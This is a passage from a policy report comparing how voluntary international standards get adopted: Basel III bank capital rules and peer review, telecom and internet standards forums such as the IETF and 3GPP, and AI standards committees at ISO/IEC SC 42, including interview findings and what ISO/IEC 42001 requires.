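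The same Basel standards have led to American plans with estimated increases in capital requirements of 16, 9 and 1.4 percent. The figures are not fully comparable because they cover different groups of banks, but they suggest that much of a standard's effect depends on the choices a country makes when turning it into national rules. No one could have predicted from the 2017 text alone whether American requirements would rise a lot or hardly at all.

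During the negotiations, American officials cited fair competition as a reason to raise foreign requirements towards the American level. In 2026, the regulators used the same argument to support lower American risk weights, pointing out that foreign banks' average weights were "materially lower" for several kinds of lending.

The United States still had no final rule in early December 2026. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). A vote by then would come nine years after the Basel agreement and almost four years after the standards were supposed to take effect.

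### Delay and deviation in Europe

The EU acted sooner but made more exceptions for its banks' customers. It applied most of the package from January 2025, two years late, with an output floor that starts at 50 percent and reaches 72.5 percent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may use a lower risk weight for many unrated companies when they calculate the floor. The EU also kept a capital discount on loans to smaller businesses that is not in the Basel text.

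The United Kingdom chose to remove that discount from its general rules, although it planned to offset the effect through requirements for individual banks. But it was slower than the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, its bank supervisor, first proposed a start date of January 2025 and later moved it to January 2027.

Britain and the European Union both delayed implementation partly because of the United States. When the British supervisor announced its last postponement in January 2025, it cited uncertainty about when the United States would implement the rules. The European Commission gave a similar reason that June when it delayed the market-risk rules to January 2027.

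Figures from the Basel Committee fit this account. By the end of September 2025, the new credit-risk and operational-risk standards and the output floor were in force in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions, and the market-risk standards in nearly 40 percent. Large European banks compete most directly with American ones in trading, so European regulators had good reason to delay the market-risk standards. Market risk is also technically difficult, which probably explains part of the difference.

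Countries can also copy one another's omissions. The 2023 American proposal included minimum collateral requirements for certain short-term loans backed by securities. Neither the EU nor the UK had adopted this part of the Basel package, and the United States dropped it too after strong opposition at home.

### Peer review and its effect on conduct

The Committee cannot punish a member that ignores a standard, but it can publicise the fact. Its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme has a colour-coded online dashboard showing each jurisdiction's progress on each standard. Officials from other members also compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel minimum, article by article, and publish a report grading them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

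Between 2012 and 2016, the programme reviewed every member's rules on the earlier risk-based capital standards. In December 2014, reviewers graded the United States largely compliant and the EU, one of the Committee's most powerful members, materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade. They gave the EU this grade even though reviewers come from authorities that will be reviewed in turn, which might tempt them to be lenient.

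One of the EU's worst results concerned derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The EU had excused banks from holding one type of capital against derivatives with ordinary companies. It kept the exemption after the review and again when it wrote the final Basel III standards into EU law. In the United States, commenters asked for a similar broad exemption, but Simpson Thacher notes that the 2026 proposal did not grant it.

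Publicity seems to have had more effect elsewhere. Several members, including Switzerland and Brazil, corrected their rules during their reviews, and the corrections counted towards their grades. The timing suggests that the reviews prompted at least some of these changes. Most closed technical gaps that nobody had much reason to defend, whereas the EU's legislators had chosen their exemption deliberately and European companies benefited from it.

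Many members have implemented the final standards late despite the dashboard. According to the Committee, the standards took effect in more than 40 percent of jurisdictions during the year to September 2025. They were in force in about 80 percent by then, so roughly half of the jurisdictions that had adopted them did so at least 21 months late. Still, 80 percent is high for standards with no legal force.

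It is hard to know how much of that adoption the programme caused. Governments that joined the Committee were probably already willing to adopt its standards, which is the selection problem von Stein raised about the IMF. The programme also covers every member, so there are no unreviewed members for comparison.

The grades also measure compliance, not how much the standards changed a country's practice, so a country whose banks already held enough capital can earn the top grade. The Committee separately checks whether banks in different countries calculate similar risk-weighted assets for similar risks, which comes closer to measuring the standards' effect. It says it cannot repeat this check for the revised standards until members have fully implemented them.

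### The dispute over American non-adoption

Cecchetti, Kress and Schoenholtz (2025), in *Basel Endgame*, argue that the American debate confused two questions: whether the United States should comply with international standards, and whether its large banks should hold more capital. They see strong grounds for answering yes to both. But they think the United States could adopt the standards without changing the total amount of capital, which would preserve international cooperation and leave the second question for later.

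The history of the 2023 proposal supports this distinction. Some of its most criticized provisions, such as the higher risk weights for mortgages, were American additions that the Basel standards did not require. Opponents of those additions defeated the whole package, including the parts that would have brought the United States into line with other countries.

The concern about cooperation is that if the United States negotiates for a clause and then ignores it, its partners will have less reason to make concessions in the next round, or to impose costs on their own banks in the meantime. The European and British postponements are evidence of the second effect. Mondaq also warns that other jurisdictions may relax their rules in response to the 2026 proposal.

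The evidence for a wider breakdown is weaker. Most members adopted the credit-risk standards and the output floor without waiting for the United States, and have so far delayed the market-risk standards more often than abandoned them.

The March 2026 proposal would raise capital by 1.4 percent, close to the neutral change that Cecchetti and colleagues recommended, but it still departs from the Basel text in many places. Keeping total capital steady may therefore make adoption politically easier without ensuring that it is complete, because individual businesses continue to ask for lower capital charges on their own activities.

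The main counterargument is that regulators must answer to the public at home, and can do so only if they are free to depart from what they agreed abroad. This argument is stronger for Basel than for the vehicle forum, which publishes its session reports and votes. Basel negotiations are confidential, and even after members of Congress asked for an investigation, the public did not learn what positions American officials had taken. The domestic proposal gave people their first chance to comment on a specific American rule. If the regulators had been obliged to adopt the Basel text regardless of the comments, the consultation would have served little purpose.

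The consultation changed the proposal, in some cases for good reasons. For example, a sound company without listed shares is not obviously a riskier borrower than a listed one. Critics had also complained that the 2023 proposal contained too little economic analysis. The 2026 version has about 150 pages, roughly ten times as much as the 2023 one.

Yet the people who respond to such a consultation are not representative of everyone affected. Large banks know what a higher requirement would cost them and can pay lawyers and economists to oppose it. The benefits of safer banks are spread across depositors and taxpayers, few of whom will send the Federal Reserve comments on risk weights. Freedom to depart from an international standard can therefore make regulators more accountable to the industry they supervise as well as to voters.

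Accountability also does not require such secret negotiations. If American officials published their positions while the Committee was still drafting, Congress and the public could object before other countries had made concessions in return. A duty to explain each departure would be less disruptive, and the vehicle agreement already requires something similar of governments that reject a text.

Peer review provides something similar, but slowly. The Committee began reviewing members' rules on the final standards in 2025. It expects to publish its report on the American leverage ratio in 2027 and its report on American rules for risk-weighted assets in 2029. If the Federal Reserve votes in December 2026, the second report will come out more than two years later.

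## Telecom and internet standards: studies of committees and firms

The Basel Committee relies on peer review and publicity to persuade its members to adopt its standards. Phone and router makers need much less persuading to adopt telecom and internet standards, because a phone that uses its own radio signals cannot connect to anyone's network. These standards are still optional, and firms compete hard to write them. The standards forums publish drafts, emails, attendance lists and patent declarations, so researchers can study their committees in large samples instead of one dispute at a time.

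### Three forums

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that dates to 1865. Its standardisation sector, ITU-T, publishes optional "Recommendations" on subjects such as telephone numbering. Companies can join and propose text, but only member states can vote.

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G and the coming 6G. It is a partnership of regional standards bodies, and companies take part by joining one of them. According to *ABI Research*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, a 3GPP specification becomes an official standard once a regional partner republishes it. The North American partner also submits the radio specifications to ITU-R, the ITU's radio sector, where states approve text that firms have already written.

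The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal members or votes. A working group needs only "rough consensus", which *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes as support from well over 51 percent of active participants. A lone objector, who could block a text under strict consensus, can be overruled at the IETF.

| Forum | Who takes part | How a text passes | Main reason to follow it |
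|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | States and companies | Consensus, with a vote by states as a last resort | Networks must connect, or a government requires it |
| 3GPP | Companies, through regional bodies | Consensus or a vote | Phones and networks must work together |
| IETF | Any individual | Rough consensus, as judged by the chair | Computers must exchange data |

Chairs have considerable power in the ITU, 3GPP and the IETF. They manage the discussion and, in 3GPP and the IETF, decide when the group has reached consensus. Baron and Kanevskaia (2023), in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, found that the ITU and 3GPP try to balance regional representation when they choose chairs, while the IETF relies more on experience and reputation. Chairs are supposed to be impartial, but many work for companies that have a stake in the result.

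### Commercial interests and delay at the IETF

The US government barred commercial traffic from the internet's main American network until 1991, and most early IETF participants were researchers or officials. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001. Simcoe used this change to test whether committees slow down when more money depends on their decisions, as the war-of-attrition model predicts.

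Simcoe's measure of commercial interest, the "suit-to-beard ratio", was the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses. Simply comparing this share with delay could mislead, because commercially important technology may also be harder to standardise. Simcoe therefore needed to know how long the same groups would have taken if nobody had been fighting over the outcome.

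IETF working groups also publish informational and experimental documents, which provided a comparison because they go through the same procedure as standards but do not receive the IETF's endorsement. If difficult technology or a slow chair caused the delays, both standards and these other documents should take longer in commercial groups, whereas a fight over whose technology becomes the standard should delay only the standards.

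Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average, while the other published documents took 595. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an extra eight months for a typical standard.

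The size of the effect depends on the method. It fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 after a correction for authors who might have moved controversial drafts off the standards track. Part of the 7.8-day estimate comes from the comparison documents, which appeared about 3.3 days sooner for each point of commercial participation. A separate estimate using only standards was 4.2 days per point, or about four months over the whole period. The eight-month figure is right only if standards, like the comparison documents, would have appeared sooner without the conflict.

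Differences between technical areas support Simcoe's explanation. Delays grew most for user-facing software, such as messaging, where companies were racing to sell new products. They grew less for the basic protocols that move data around the network, which were mostly settled before the commercial boom.

The study does not establish whether commercial conflict made standards weaker. In an earlier draft of the paper, Simcoe found that the standards which took longer to develop were later cited more often. This could mean that long arguments improve standards, or that important subjects attract both arguments and citations. But the delays show that firms will fight over an endorsement that binds nobody. The informational documents met little opposition, partly because companies had little to lose from them. Quick agreement on an AI standard could likewise mean that participants don't expect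 it to matter.

### Picking winners and making them

A technology often spreads after a committee puts it in a standard, but it might have spread anyway. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, Rysman and Simcoe (2008) tried to find out whether the committee's choice makes a difference. Participants usually have to disclose any patents they know a draft might use, so the disclosure archives record which inventions a standard might have used and when they were disclosed.

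Rysman and Simcoe found 724 US patents in the archives of the ITU, the IETF, the American National Standards Institute and IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, and counted how often later patents cited them. Citations are a rough measure of an invention's importance, since inventors must identify the earlier work theirs builds on.

Before disclosure, the patents already received about twice as many citations as ordinary patents from the same field and year. After disclosure, the rate rose by 19 to 47 percent, depending on which earlier years were used as the baseline. When Rysman and Simcoe estimated both effects together, selection explained about 80 percent of the difference from ordinary patents, and disclosure explained the other 20 percent. These committees mostly picked technologies that were already important, much as the IMF treaty attracted governments that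 were already willing to comply.

The committees may not have caused all of the 20 percent increase in citations. Citations began to rise about two years before disclosure, perhaps because committee members already knew about the patents, or because committees chose technologies just as they were becoming popular. Publicity could also explain some of the increase. It cannot easily explain why companies' citations of their own patents rose by a similar amount, but that rise was not statistically significant.

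The archives also do not show whether each draft became a standard, and citations do not measure sales. Still, if even part of the increase is real, a firm has good reason to want its technology in the text. IBM spent an estimated $500 million on standards work in 2005.

### Influence that starts outside the committee

Much of the work behind a 3GPP specification happens in other organisations, including industry consortia, which are private groups in which companies develop or promote a particular technology. Many 3GPP members belong to several consortia. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed firms over time to find out whether these memberships gave them more influence in 3GPP.

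Leiponen found that firms that took part in consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications, and that the connections they made there helped them with requests to change specifications already under way. A firm with a large mobile business might join more consortia and submit more proposals anyway, so Leiponen used a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms, both of which changed firms' connections. This makes the results more convincing than a simple correlation. They concern influence over the text of the specifications and don't show what companies later built.

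Leiponen's findings also suggest that a committee's records can omit part of how it reached agreement. Rivals may have settled their differences in a consortium before the 3GPP meeting began. Small companies that cannot afford the consortium's fees would miss that discussion, even though 3GPP was open to them. Leiponen advises policymakers to keep such fees low.

Governments can also change who has influence without proposing any text. In May 2019, the United States restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecom company. Some American firms then limited their standards work or stayed away because they feared that sharing technical information in a meeting with Huawei would break the law. According to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, the Commerce Department later clarified that firms needed no licence to release certain technology for legitimate standards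 work.

Chen's *Who steps into the void?* uses the proposals of 67 firms at 535 3GPP meetings to study which other companies benefited from the sanctions. Firms gained influence if their technology could replace that of either side, or if they were connected to both sides and could pass information between them.

### Chinese and American contributions

Huawei submits more to 3GPP than any other company. IEEE ComSoc published these counts of contributions to the 5G standards from ABI Research, a market research firm:

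| Company | Home country | Contributions | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | Finland | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | United States | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |

Huawei's approval rate is only a little higher than its rivals', so its lead comes mainly from submitting more proposals. Raw counts also give a small correction the same weight as a new radio design. In a student thesis, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, Xu (2025) tried to correct for this by using language models to help sort change requests into four levels of impact. Xu found that Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson still had the most technical influence among companies in Release 18, a recent set of 5G specifications, and that China had the most among countries.

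Xu also found that the United States often had more influence through governance roles, such as committee chairs, than its technical contributions would suggest. Xu interprets this as a strategic focus on controlling procedure. Experience may be a simpler explanation. Baron and Kanevskaia describe it as the most important predictor of who becomes a chair, and American companies have taken part for longer than most Chinese ones.

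Baron and Kanevskaia's own data make Chinese influence look more limited. The Chinese share of attendees had grown at 3GPP, the IETF and IEEE's Wi-Fi group, but Western participants were still a clear majority in each. Chinese participants also made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees. But Huawei had more attendees than any other organisation in all three forums, and it held a disproportionate share of chairs, as large companies generally do. Chinese influence therefore looks smaller when measured by country than by company.

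Huawei is still at or near the top in more recent figures. MLex (2026) reported in January on an analysis by its parent company, LexisNexis, in which Huawei had the most 5G patent families and led in substantive submissions to 3GPP. IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines vs 6G specs* reports that Qualcomm came first in a separate LexisNexis ranking that tried to measure the value of patents.

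The same post quotes Juan Montojo, a Qualcomm executive, as saying that 3GPP had made it harder for companies from one region to dominate. The officials of a working group can no longer all come from the same region, and a multinational can claim only the region of its headquarters. Montojo works for a competitor of Huawei, but the rules restrict Qualcomm too.

In Washington, the concern is about voting as well as numbers. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, described accusations that Chinese representatives vote as a bloc. Carnegie Endowment (2023) replied that the Chinese government is not trustworthy in these forums, but that Washington misunderstands what standards do and how the organisations work. The danger of bloc voting is greatest where each state has one vote, as at the ITU, and smallest at the IETF, where a chair can discount a crowd of people who repeat the same point.

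The US government has also tried to organise the American side for 6G through a new alliance led by its telecom agency. The alliance will probably shape what American companies propose, but 3GPP will still write the specifications and ITU-R will still approve them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026). Even with government support, American companies will still have to persuade their rivals to accept their proposals.

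### The duty that comes with taking part

Participants in these forums do not have to adopt the standard, but they usually take on an obligation about patents. Rysman and Simcoe cite legal scholar Mark Lemley's survey of the rules of 36 standards bodies. Only two bodies required members to search their full patent holdings. Twenty-seven, including the ITU and the IETF, told members to disclose as soon as possible any relevant patents they already knew about.

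Many bodies also ask the patent owner to offer licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. At the ITU, an owner can refuse, but the Recommendation must then leave out the patented technology. The IETF requires disclosure but not a promise to license.

These rules protect companies that adopt a standard from late patent claims, like the one Dell made over computer graphics in the 1990s. A patent owner that has promised licences must grant them to its competitors even if it never uses the standard itself. A licensing promise therefore commits a company to more than a yes vote does, but it shows only that the company will let others use its technology.

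The duty can be hard to apply because disclosures are often vague. Of the 1,664 disclosures that Rysman and Simcoe collected, only 20 to 30 percent named a US patent. Some companies listed their patents and licence terms in detail, while others said only that they were willing to license whatever they might own.

Courts can enforce such promises. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that English courts could set the terms of a worldwide licence on the basis of a promise to a European standards body.

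Patents also give companies a motive to take part, because a company with patents in a mobile standard earns money when other firms follow it. Licensing brought in 14 percent of Qualcomm's revenue in 2024 but about 39 percent of its pre-tax earnings, according to IEEE ComSoc. A safety standard that requires a test but no patented technology offers no such income, so its drafters need other reasons to want it adopted.

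### WAPI: adoption without international agreement

In 2003, the Chinese government announced that wireless network equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. WAPI was incompatible with ordinary Wi-Fi security. Its encryption algorithm was secret, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of the Chinese companies the government had allowed to use it. Foreign chipmakers and the US government objected, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

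China also proposed WAPI as an international standard through ISO and IEC. In 2006, the national standards bodies rejected it and approved a rival security design from IEEE. The Chinese participants had their government's backing but could not persuade enough other countries.

After failing to win the international vote, China used control of its own market to get WAPI into foreign companies' phones. Around 2009, Chinese regulators began to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers including Apple added it to the models they sold in China. They kept the usual Wi-Fi security as well, so the phones still worked with ordinary networks. The number of phones that support WAPI is a poor measure of how many people use it, because a manufacturer can include a standard just to get permission to sell.

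### New IP: influence without adoption

In 2019, Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed that ITU-T begin work on "New IP", a new set of internet protocols. They argued that the existing protocols would not meet the needs of future uses such as holographic communication. According to OXIL, a British research consultancy, the new protocols would not have interoperated with the existing ones. Baron and Kanevskaia note that opponents also saw the proposal as an attempt to move decisions about the internet from the IETF to a forum run by governments.

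The IETF told the ITU in 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs cited for New IP. Western governments and companies also objected, and the ITU did not adopt the proposal, though some of its ideas later returned under other names.

The ITU was a promising place for Huawei to propose New IP because Chinese participants had gained many leadership positions there and introduced a large number of proposals. But they could not turn this influence into agreement on New IP, and agreement would not have guaranteed adoption. A company that switched to incompatible protocols alone would have cut its customers off from the rest of the internet, unless it built a way to translate between the two systems.

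A Recommendation might have had more effect through governments. Baron and Kanevskaia report that countries in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as regulation. If enough of them had required New IP, it could have gained a market without the support of the companies that run most of the internet. This helps explain why opponents took an optional text so seriously.

### How far safety requirements share the incentive to adopt

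Compatibility standards can spread without enforcement because each company gains more from a standard when others use it too. Suppose, for example, that adopting a standard costs a company 3 units, and the company gains 10 units multiplied by the share of other companies that use it. It will adopt if it expects more than 30 percent of the others to do so. A committee's endorsement can create that expectation, and once most companies have adopted, none of them gains by leaving. If companies expect fewer than 30 percent to adopt, they all stay out, even though they would all be better off if everyone adopted.

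Suppose a safety test also costs 3 but saves the company only 1 in accidents and lawsuits, because most of the benefit goes to the public. The company will skip the test whether 10 percent or 90 percent of its rivals run it. A committee's endorsement alone won't change that. A customer, insurer or regulator has to make the test worth at least 2 more to the company.

Even internet standards contain some requirements that companies or users can gain by ignoring. TCP, the main protocol for sending data, has rules that make a computer send more slowly when the network is congested. A computer that ignores them can still connect, and may take more than its fair share of capacity from other users. Simcoe mentions an informational IETF document that lists the harm manufacturers cause others by not following the protocol properly.

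Some safety measures resemble compatibility standards because they work only if both sides use them. Two devices cannot set up an encrypted connection unless they share a method. In AI, a common format for incident reports, or for labels on machine-generated content, would become more useful as more companies used it. A rule that a developer must delay releasing a model after a failed safety test is different, since a developer that ignores it can still serve the same customers. If a standard contains both kinds of requirement, companies may adopt the format and ignore the delay rule.

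The need for compatibility can also make products less safe. A manufacturer that removes an old, insecure connection method may lose customers who still own older devices, so it has a reason to keep the method long after engineers have found a better one.

Rysman and Simcoe say that much work remains to learn how far their results on compatibility standards apply to voluntary codes of conduct, such as those for sustainable forestry and fair trade. Simcoe adds that in other settings the main problem may be whether participants comply after they agree. The IETF study could largely set that problem aside because a company that departed from a compatibility standard mostly harmed itself.

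## AI standards committees: interviews, participation counts and published texts

A phone maker has to follow mobile standards for its phones to connect to a network, but an AI company can usually sell its model without following international AI standards. AI committees therefore have more trouble attracting companies and getting them to use the standards they write.

The main international committee is Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published standards from SC 42 and 31 participating countries. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* later reported 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

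### How SC 42 approves a standard

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. The procedures that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July require participating members to vote and contribute to meetings, and allow observers to attend and comment. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) said these procedures would replace the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1 from 5 October.

ISO and IEC enforce participation but not adoption. A participating member that misses a required vote gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it doesn't answer satisfactorily within four weeks. A member that votes for a standard but never publishes it in its own country faces no similar consequence.

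| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to go forward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on starting the project, usually for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, at least five of which also name experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft, usually for 8 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
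| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote, for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote, for 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |

The voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks, although a committee can sometimes skip the committee stage or the approval stage. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless they grant a single extension of up to a year.

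The consensus requirement is weaker in SC 42 than in the vehicle forum, where one objection can stop a global technical regulation. The SC 42 chair has to look for sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests" and try to resolve it. But under the procedures such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the chair can record it and proceed.

The voting rules give groups of countries more power than individual countries. If all 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, 12 votes against will block a draft. If 15 of the 45 abstain, 8 votes against are enough, because abstentions don't count. If all 45 vote and the 25 observers all vote yes, blocking the draft takes 16.

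JTC 1 applied the same two thresholds to DIS 29500, an office document format developed by Microsoft. The draft failed its first vote in September 2007. After a meeting to address the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed. Quality Digest reported that 75 percent of JTC 1's participating members had voted yes and that 14 percent of all votes were negative. Publication of an ISO/IEC standard therefore doesn't mean that every country accepted it.

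A vote against an enquiry or approval draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons. This rule discourages obstruction, but a country that dislikes a fairness clause for moral or political reasons has to find a technical objection to it, so readers of the comments may not learn the real motive.

Companies have no vote in SC 42, but their employees can join working groups as experts appointed by a national body. Non-profit organisations can apply for liaison status, which lets them comment and in some cases propose projects. ISO's list of liaison organisations includes the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It does not include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, or any government AI safety institute, though their staff could still take part through national bodies.

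The ITU and IEEE also write AI standards. The ITU has concentrated on the use of AI in telecom networks. IEEE, whose members are individuals and organisations, has published a standard on dealing with algorithmic bias and is preparing criteria for evaluating large language models.

### What 50 interviews found

Roberts and Ziosi, of the University of Oxford, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. To get different points of view, they chose people who write standards at ISO, IEC or similar bodies, people who work for competing organisations such as business consortia, and people who use standards in government or companies. The study focuses on harmful bias in large language models, which they chose because the policy debate about bias is fairly mature. They do not claim that this case represents all of AI.

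Interviewees generally thought international standards could help and respected the established bodies' procedures, but they said few organisations adopt the AI standards. One reason was that business consortia and government safety institutes publish competing guidance and benchmarks faster and work more closely with the leading developers. Several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options.

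They saw two ways to increase adoption. Governments could refer to the standards in law, as the EU is doing with its own, or customers could demand certificates. Certifying a language model is difficult because the developer keeps changing it, so a certificate may soon be out of date. Certifying the organisation's procedures partly avoids this problem. Roberts and Ziosi add that few AI customers have enough market power to require certification, because companies in many industries buy the same general-purpose models.

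One interviewee called the AI work the most diverse standards process they had joined. Others said that small companies, civil society groups and poorer countries still had little influence. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained. Under the voting rules, abstentions make it easier for a small group of other countries to block a draft.

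Some large technology companies were very active and placed experts in several countries' national committees, while interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi report two explanations for this absence: these companies have no tradition of standards work, and their products do not need a common standard to function. The absence matters to anyone using a standard to judge frontier developers, because agreement among committee members is almost no evidence of the intentions of a company that did not take part.

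Many interviewees doubted that technical committees could settle questions of fairness. One cited the four-fifths rule used in the United States, which treats a hiring process as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most favoured group's. The interviewee said a system built to follow that rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Committees can avoid such conflicts by redefining the problem. ISO/IEC TR 24027, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not address fairness directly.

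The last complaint was that the work is slow. ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months, so a project that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 could have finished as late as November 2025. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved. Some interviewees also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. A committee may therefore have to choose between being more representative and being faster.

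Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should write general standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations. This division of labour is sensible if the two kinds of organisation cooperate. If they don't, a company can meet the general standard and pair it with the weakest specification, a form of the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole describe.

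### What insiders cannot tell an interviewer

Interviews are useful here because so little is public, but a sample chosen for variety cannot show how common a problem is. For example, if 10 of the 50 interviewees complained about large companies, it would not follow that a fifth of all participants share the complaint.

Many interviewees also had something to gain from their answers. One joked that some people who write standards see every problem as a nail for ISO to hammer. People from competing consortia have the opposite incentive, to describe ISO as slow and outdated. Interviewing both groups helps reveal these biases but doesn't remove them.

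Insiders may also be wrong about cause and effect. An expert who watched a company's employees dominate a meeting may reasonably believe that the employees weakened the standard. To test this, a researcher would need the clause as it stood before and after the meeting, and the arguments for changing it. People who attend meetings also cannot observe what hundreds of companies do with the published text, so their statements about low adoption are informed impressions. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who adopts which standards.

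### What participation counts measure

Counts of committee posts are easier to obtain, and they show a large increase in Chinese participation. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, compiles more than two decades of ISO and IEC records. Its figures cover every subject, so they provide only background for AI.

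| Measure for China | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership positions (secretariats and working-group convenors) | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 |
| ISO committees in which it is a participating member | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 |
| IEC committee secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 |

By 2023, China had the third-largest share of ISO leadership positions, but OECD countries together still held 84 percent. At the IEC, Germany held 38 secretariats and the United States held 27, both well ahead of China. The Centre also compared ISO and IEC posts with patents and scientific articles. By both measures, China held fewer posts than its output would predict, and several European countries held more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the patent figures, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

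Membership counts can be a poor measure of how active a country is. A country counts as one participating member of a committee whether it sends one quiet delegate or five well-prepared ones. Iran, for example, joined 149 more ISO committees between 2017 and 2024, and the United States Studies Centre could not explain the increase.

National totals also obscure how many participants work for the same company. A multinational with offices in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney can pay employees in each office to join that country's delegation. Together they may have more influence than many governments, but the data list them as American, British, German, Singaporean and Australian experts.

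Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports a November statement by China's market regulator that the country had led 78 international AI standards projects. Of these, 29 cover common subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator coordinated 15 technical bodies on the sectoral standards, so the total extends well beyond SC 42. Xinhua does not define "led" or separate published standards from drafts. The regulator also described a guideline on the risks of generative AI as the world's first international standards proposal on governing that technology, but a proposal still has to pass several votes.

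*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) counts differently and gives a very different picture of China's role. It uses a US government list to identify committees important to AI, and finds that China was active in them between 2017 and 2023 but held none of their secretariats. Both counts can be correct, because a country can lead individual projects without running the committee.

Each role brings some power. A secretariat helps set priorities and the agenda, and a chair judges whether there is consensus. But the procedures require chairs, secretariats and project leaders to act in an international capacity, not for their own countries. The chair has no vote, and a project editor must follow the group's instructions. These rules are hard to enforce against subtle favouritism, but they mean a project leader can spend three years on a text that other countries have largely rewritten.

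To measure influence on content, a researcher would have to find out whose proposed wording survived, and even that would not measure adoption. China's 2021 standards strategy aimed to align 85 percent of its domestic standards with international ones. China could do this by adopting foreign ideas at home or by persuading ISO to adopt Chinese ones, and the United States Studies Centre found it unclear which the strategy meant.

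The Centre also cites a study commissioned by the US government, in which American companies judged ISO and IEC to be robust and saw only a minimal increase in effective Chinese influence. They were more worried about ITU-T. Chinese companies' share of contributions to telecom standards at the ITU rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, and participants complained of dozens of "low-quality proposals". Some Chinese subsidies reward companies for the number of proposals they submit, which could produce this result without increasing Chinese influence on the standards themselves.

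### What the published texts require

AI standards can contain process duties (such as keeping records of a risk assessment), test methods, and numerical limits (such as a maximum error rate). The documents most relevant to a frontier developer contain mainly process duties and test methods.

| Document | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Process duties |
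| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Testing AI systems throughout their life cycle | Test methods |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Checking AI systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Test methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Finding and reducing unwanted bias | Statistical measures and treatments |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit its own procedures and correct failures. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

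MLCommons, which helped to write the testing series, reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. This is a success for a group that has no vote in SC 42, but the citations do not oblige anyone to run the benchmarks or reach a particular score.

A developer might find that its new model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. Under 42001, it should already have a procedure for assessing that risk and someone responsible for the decision. The 42119 standards can help it plan the tests and explain the results to an auditor. But neither 42001 nor the testing methods specify what result should delay the release. Two developers could get the same result, follow their own procedures correctly and make opposite decisions, and an auditor could find that both comply with 42001.

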